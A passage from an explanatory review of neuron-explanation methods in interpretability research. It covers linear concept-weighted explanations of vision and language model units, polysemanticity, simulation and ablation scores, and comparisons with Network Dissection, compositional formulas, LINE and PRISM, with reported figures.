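A lemur is also a mammal, so the prediction for a picture labelled "lemur" is 2.12 + 0.36 + 0.44 = 2.92. The prediction is 1.63 for a drink, 0.80 for a dog and 0.44 for a car. The unit's strongest responses were above 5, higher than any prediction the formula can give. The formula also gives the same prediction for every lemur picture, although the unit responds to some much more than to others.

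### Responses below the maximum

Many methods describe a unit using only the images that activate it most. To test how much these images matter, Oikarinen and Weng set each ResNet-50 unit's activation to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image.

| Most activating images | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.3% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
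| 1,000 (2%) | 10% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77% |

Each of the top 100 images matters about eight times as much as an average image, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total effect. Replacing activations with zero probably makes the effect look more evenly spread than it is. Rectified units that average over a whole image are rarely at zero, so this also removes their ordinary background level. Replacing each activation with the unit's mean would probably give the strongest images a larger share.

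### A unit for snow and dogs

One ResNet-50 unit responds most strongly to snow scenes, and its explanation begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. At lower activations, the unit responds to dogs and similar animals. The older methods that Oikarinen and Weng compared described only the strongest responses and missed the dogs.

A simplified unit with invented numbers shows how much such a description can miss. Suppose that 1% of images contain snow, another 10% contain dogs, none contain both, and the response is

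$$r = 2.6\,\text{snow} + 0.8\,\text{dog} + 0.4$$

A unit responds with 3.0 to images of snow, 1.2 to images of dogs and 0.4 to all other images. Out of 50,000 images, the 500 that activate it most all show snow. Yet "snow" alone explains only 52% of the variance in its responses, because dog images are ten times as common as snow images. Adding "dog" explains the rest.

Researchers call a unit *polysemantic* if it responds strongly to several concepts that people consider unrelated. Such a unit can have a single filter on the layer below. For example, if activation $h_1$ signals snow and $h_2$ signals dogs, the unit $\max(0,\, 2.6\,h_1 + 0.8\,h_2)$ responds to both concepts through one filter. The model complex cell, by contrast, needs two pixel filters to respond to one concept. The number of concepts in a unit's explanation can therefore differ from its number of filters.

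*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, attributes polysemantic units partly to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) examined how this changes in larger models by looking for pairs of units in separately trained models that were each other's closest match on the same inputs. The number of matched units grew roughly as the total number of units to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, a model with ten times as many units has three to five times as many matched ones, so their share falls to between a third and a half of what it was.

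In language models with up to 30 billion parameters, the matched units became more selective as models grew, while the other units remained less selective. If the trend continues, a single label will suit a smaller share of the units in larger models.

The snow-and-dog pattern also occurs in language models. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examined polysemantic units in GPT-2 and found that different concepts mostly produced responses around different average levels, with limited overlap. In some units, the levels overlapped completely. A weighted sum can describe both kinds of unit, but the size of the response indicates the concept only in units with limited overlap.

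### Simulation and ablation scores

A *simulation score* measures how well an explanation predicts a unit's responses to new inputs. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it for language models in 2023. They gave GPT-4 an explanation, asked it to predict the unit's activations on new text, and computed the correlation between the predicted and actual activations (*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 2026).

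Oikarinen and Weng adapted this to images. They scored the concepts in the test images with a different SigLIP model from the one used to find the explanations, put those scores into each formula, and correlated the predictions with the unit's responses. The table gives average correlations for units near the end of five networks. CLIP-Dissect, which uses an image-text model to choose one label per unit, was the best earlier method on all five.

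| Network and training data | CLIP-Dissect | Linear, from labels | Linear, from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.187 | 0.292 | 0.377 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.221 | 0.339 | 0.437 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.230 | 0.433 | 0.497 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.172 | 0.324 | 0.349 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | 0.055 | 0.188 | 0.218 |

A correlation of 0.377 corresponds to about 14% of the variance explained, and 0.187 to about 3.5%. The unexplained 86% in the first case reflects errors in the explanation or in the concept scores, not noise. A few units in the vision transformers had correlations above 0.9, so the procedure can produce high scores when a unit has a simple description.

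Scores were lower in earlier layers. In the first three blocks of ResNet-50, the SigLIP version averaged 0.22 to 0.27. Early units respond to small patches, while the method scores concepts for the whole image. The greedy search made little difference to accuracy. Keeping the five concepts with the highest weights gave the same average of 0.377 in the last block.

An *ablation score* measures whether the prediction can stand in for the unit inside the network. Let $L(x)$ be the network's loss on an image, $L_{\hat r}(x)$ the loss after replacing the unit's response with the prediction, and $L_{\bar r}(x)$ the loss after replacing it with its mean. The score is

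$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\sum_x |L_{\hat r}(x) - L(x)|}{\sum_x |L_{\bar r}(x) - L(x)|}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. Before computing the score, Oikarinen and Weng rescaled the predictions to change the loss as little as possible. The SigLIP version averaged 0.073 in ResNet-50, compared with 0.022 for CLIP-Dissect. Replacing a unit's activations with the SigLIP version's predictions therefore changed the loss 93% as much, on average, as replacing them with the mean.

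This low figure is about what the correlation implies. After the best rescaling, a prediction with correlation $\rho$ has errors whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$ times that of the response. If the loss changes in proportion to the size of the error, and the errors have a similarly shaped distribution to the response, then

$$\alpha \approx 1 - \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$$

The formula gives 0.074 for a correlation of 0.377, and 0.044 for the label version, whose measured score was 0.043. It underestimates the scores of the weaker methods. According to the formula, an explanation would need a correlation of 0.87 to remove half of the disturbance.

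### Which scores detect a wrong explanation

An explanation can be too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats, or too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether 18 scoring methods can detect these errors. They imitated narrow explanations by removing half of a concept's labels at random, and broad ones by adding random labels until the concept had twice as many.

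Only five methods reliably gave lower scores in both cases. One of them, correlation, was also the best at identifying the right explanation for units with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer.

Rare concepts caused most of the failures. Suppose a unit responds with 1 to dalmatians, which appear in 1% of images, and with 0 to everything else. Removing the label from half of the dalmatian images lowers the explanation's accuracy only from 100% to 99.5%, and doubling the number of labels by wrongly labeling other images as dalmatians lowers it only to 99%. The correlation falls from 1 to about 0.70 in both cases.

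Many studies ask people whether an explanation matches a unit's most activating images. This test cannot detect an overly broad explanation. If a unit responds only to dalmatians, "animal" matches its top images as well as "dalmatian" does. Computing a correlation on a sample of half strongly activating inputs and half random ones has a similar weakness, and gave the overly broad explanation a lower score for only about 60% of units. An explanation can therefore be too broad and still score high on such samples, which Bills and colleagues used.

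### Labels, logical formulas and sentences

Network Dissection, one of the earliest automatic methods, gives each unit one label. It marks the places in images where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%, then finds the concept whose outlined regions overlap most with those places. It measures overlap by *intersection over union*, the area both cover divided by the area either covers.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection to logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". In a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, allowing up to ten concepts per formula raised the mean overlap from 0.059 to 0.099. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", but a longer formula showed that the unit detected sports fields in general, apart from football fields, and raised its overlap from 0.05 to 0.17.

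Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 units and their formulas by hand. They judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic.

There are too many possible formulas to test, so the search extends only the ten best at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that always finds the formula with the greatest overlap, within the usual limits on its form. When concepts overlapped in the images, 10% to 40% of the formulas from the older search were not the best available.

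Logical formulas treat a response as either on or off. In the simplified snow-and-dog unit, a cut at the top 0.5% of responses would keep only snow. But formulas can express combinations that a weighted sum cannot. Suppose two independent concepts each appear in 10% of images. The best weighted sum explains 95% of the variance for a unit that responds to either concept, but only 18% for a unit that responds only when both are present.

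Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, compared these kinds of explanation using simulation scores.

| Type of explanation | Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| One label | CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| One label | Linear method limited to one concept | 0.241 | 0.297 |
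| Logical formula | Mu and Andreas | 0.140 | 0.047 |
| Logical formula | INVERT | 0.234 | 0.110 |
| Sentence or phrase | MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 |
| Sentence or phrase | Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| Sentence or phrase | MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| Weighted sum | Linear method, SigLIP version | 0.377 | 0.349 |

For ResNet-50, the linear method explains 5.8% of the variance with only one concept, compared with 3.6% for CLIP-Dissect, because it chooses that concept better. Adding more concepts raises the explained variance to 14%.

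The score measures how well an explanation predicts the whole range of a unit's responses. This favours the linear method, which chooses its concepts and weights to make that prediction, whereas most of the other methods aim to describe only the strongest responses. Network Dissection and the formulas of Mu and Andreas also score low partly because their concept list lacks the animal species that many ImageNet units detect.

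Descriptions in ordinary language can use any concept, but the methods that generate them tend to make them too specific. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) tried to improve them through repeated trials. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's mean response to the pictures becomes the concept's score. The language model receives the scores and proposes another concept. After ten rounds, the winning label was a new one for 25% of units on average, and an ImageNet class name for the rest. One unit's label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

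LINE had an average correlation of 0.047, compared with 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect. These figures are not comparable with those in the table. For ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.033 in the LINE study and 0.190 in the comparison above, so the scoring procedures differ greatly. Zaigrajew and colleagues did not test linear explanations. They note that LINE may explore only one role of a polysemantic unit, since it searches for the concept that produces the highest response.

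*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each unit in a language model several descriptions. It takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the unit's responses, sorts them by meaning into five clusters, and has a language model describe each cluster. If the five descriptions are similar, the unit probably has one role. In GPT-2 XL, one unit that OpenAI had labelled as possibly having a single role responded to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

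The PRISM paper tests a description by generating text that matches it and estimating the probability that the unit responds more strongly to this text than to unrelated text. For GPT-2 XL, this probability averaged 0.85 for the best of a unit's five descriptions and 0.65 across all five, where chance is 0.5. But descriptions borrowed from other units reached 0.65 when only the best of the five counted, so part of the 0.85 comes from having five attempts. PRISM's descriptions have no weights and do not cover responses below the top 1%.

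### Correlated concepts

Different weights can give the same predictions. Suppose a concept list includes "cat", "dog" and "pet", and every pet in the images is either a cat or a dog, but never both. Then the formulas

$$2\,\text{pet} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2\,\text{cat} + 2\,\text{dog}$$

make identical predictions for every image. The sparsity penalty selects the first because its weights are smaller in total. That choice reflects a preference for short explanations, not evidence that the unit detects pets as a category. ImageNet's labels have exactly this structure, because each broad category is the sum of its classes.

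When two concepts tend to appear together, as skis and snow do, their weights are uncertain. If their scores have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each weight is about three times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. A unit that responds only to snow could receive a large weight for "ski" because nearly every photograph of skis contains snow. To separate the two concepts, a researcher needs pictures of one without the other, such as skis in a shop and snowy slopes without skiers.

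The scoring model affects the weights too. For the lemur unit, the SigLIP version gave 3.52 × cup, 3.20 × lemur, 2.89 × Newfoundland dog, 2.55 × spitz, 1.97 × angora and 1.32 × mammal. The label version gave "lemur" a weight of 2.12 and included no dog breeds. SigLIP often produces larger weights, probably because its scores are on a different scale from the labels. A weight can therefore be interpreted only alongside the other concepts in the sum and the model that scored them.

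Editing images gives more direct evidence. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image generator to remove one object from a photograph while keeping the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano brought one unit's response close to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another unit. But the generator sometimes failed to remove the object or made other changes, which made it hard to interpret a response that did not fall as expected.

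### Concepts missing from the list

A method that chooses from a fixed list cannot name anything outside it. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) calls Network Dissection's need for a comprehensive set of concepts and labelled images a strong assumption. A missing concept can also make a unit look polysemantic. Mu and Andreas found a unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The three objects seem unrelated, but all have vertical rails, which were not on the list. Of the 88 units they judged meaningful, 28 had a common theme of this kind that was not obvious from the names in the formula.

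A longer list does not always help. Oikarinen and Weng tested three lists for ResNet-50:

| Concept list | Number of concepts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet class names | 1,000 | 0.338 |
| Class names, labels from another data set and common nouns | 8,438 | 0.377 |
| Most common English words | 20,000 | 0.356 |

The longest list did worse than the middle one, perhaps because it lacked some of the precise class names and contained more irrelevant words. The class names alone explained 11% of the variance, and the best list explained 14%. This gain is modest, so adding more nouns of the same kind probably would not explain most of the remaining variance.

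### One model scoring another

Oikarinen and Weng found and tested the SigLIP explanations with models from the same family, which may make the same mistakes. They repeated the test with CLIP, an older image-text model from a different family. The average for ResNet-50 fell from 0.377 to 0.296 for the SigLIP version, from 0.292 to 0.255 for the label version, and from 0.187 to 0.173 for CLIP-Dissect. The ranking stayed the same, but the SigLIP version's average fell the most, and its explained variance dropped from 14% to 9%. CLIP is less accurate at detecting which concepts are present, which probably accounts for some of the drop in all three.

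Explanation scores for language models have similar problems. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the pipeline account for most of the variance in automatic scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies structural shortcuts in the data used for scoring. One of its controls is a small model that is given a blank explanation and learns to predict which tokens activate a latent. Its success must come from patterns in the text excerpts, so an explanation should get credit only for improving on this control's predictions.

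For vision units, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the scoring model with paid human raters. They tested five methods on 100 units in each of two networks and asked two raters to mark which of 90 images contained the concept. They combined the ratings statistically because individual raters made errors about 13% of the time.

The linear method had the highest average correlation in both networks. With human ratings alone, its correlation was 0.178 in ResNet-50 and 0.151 in ViT-B/16, compared with 0.158 and 0.123 for the best alternatives. Standard errors were between 0.011 and 0.018, so these leads are small relative to the uncertainty. The study limited every explanation to one concept to keep the comparison simple, so it did not test whether the larger gain from adding several concepts also appears in human ratings.
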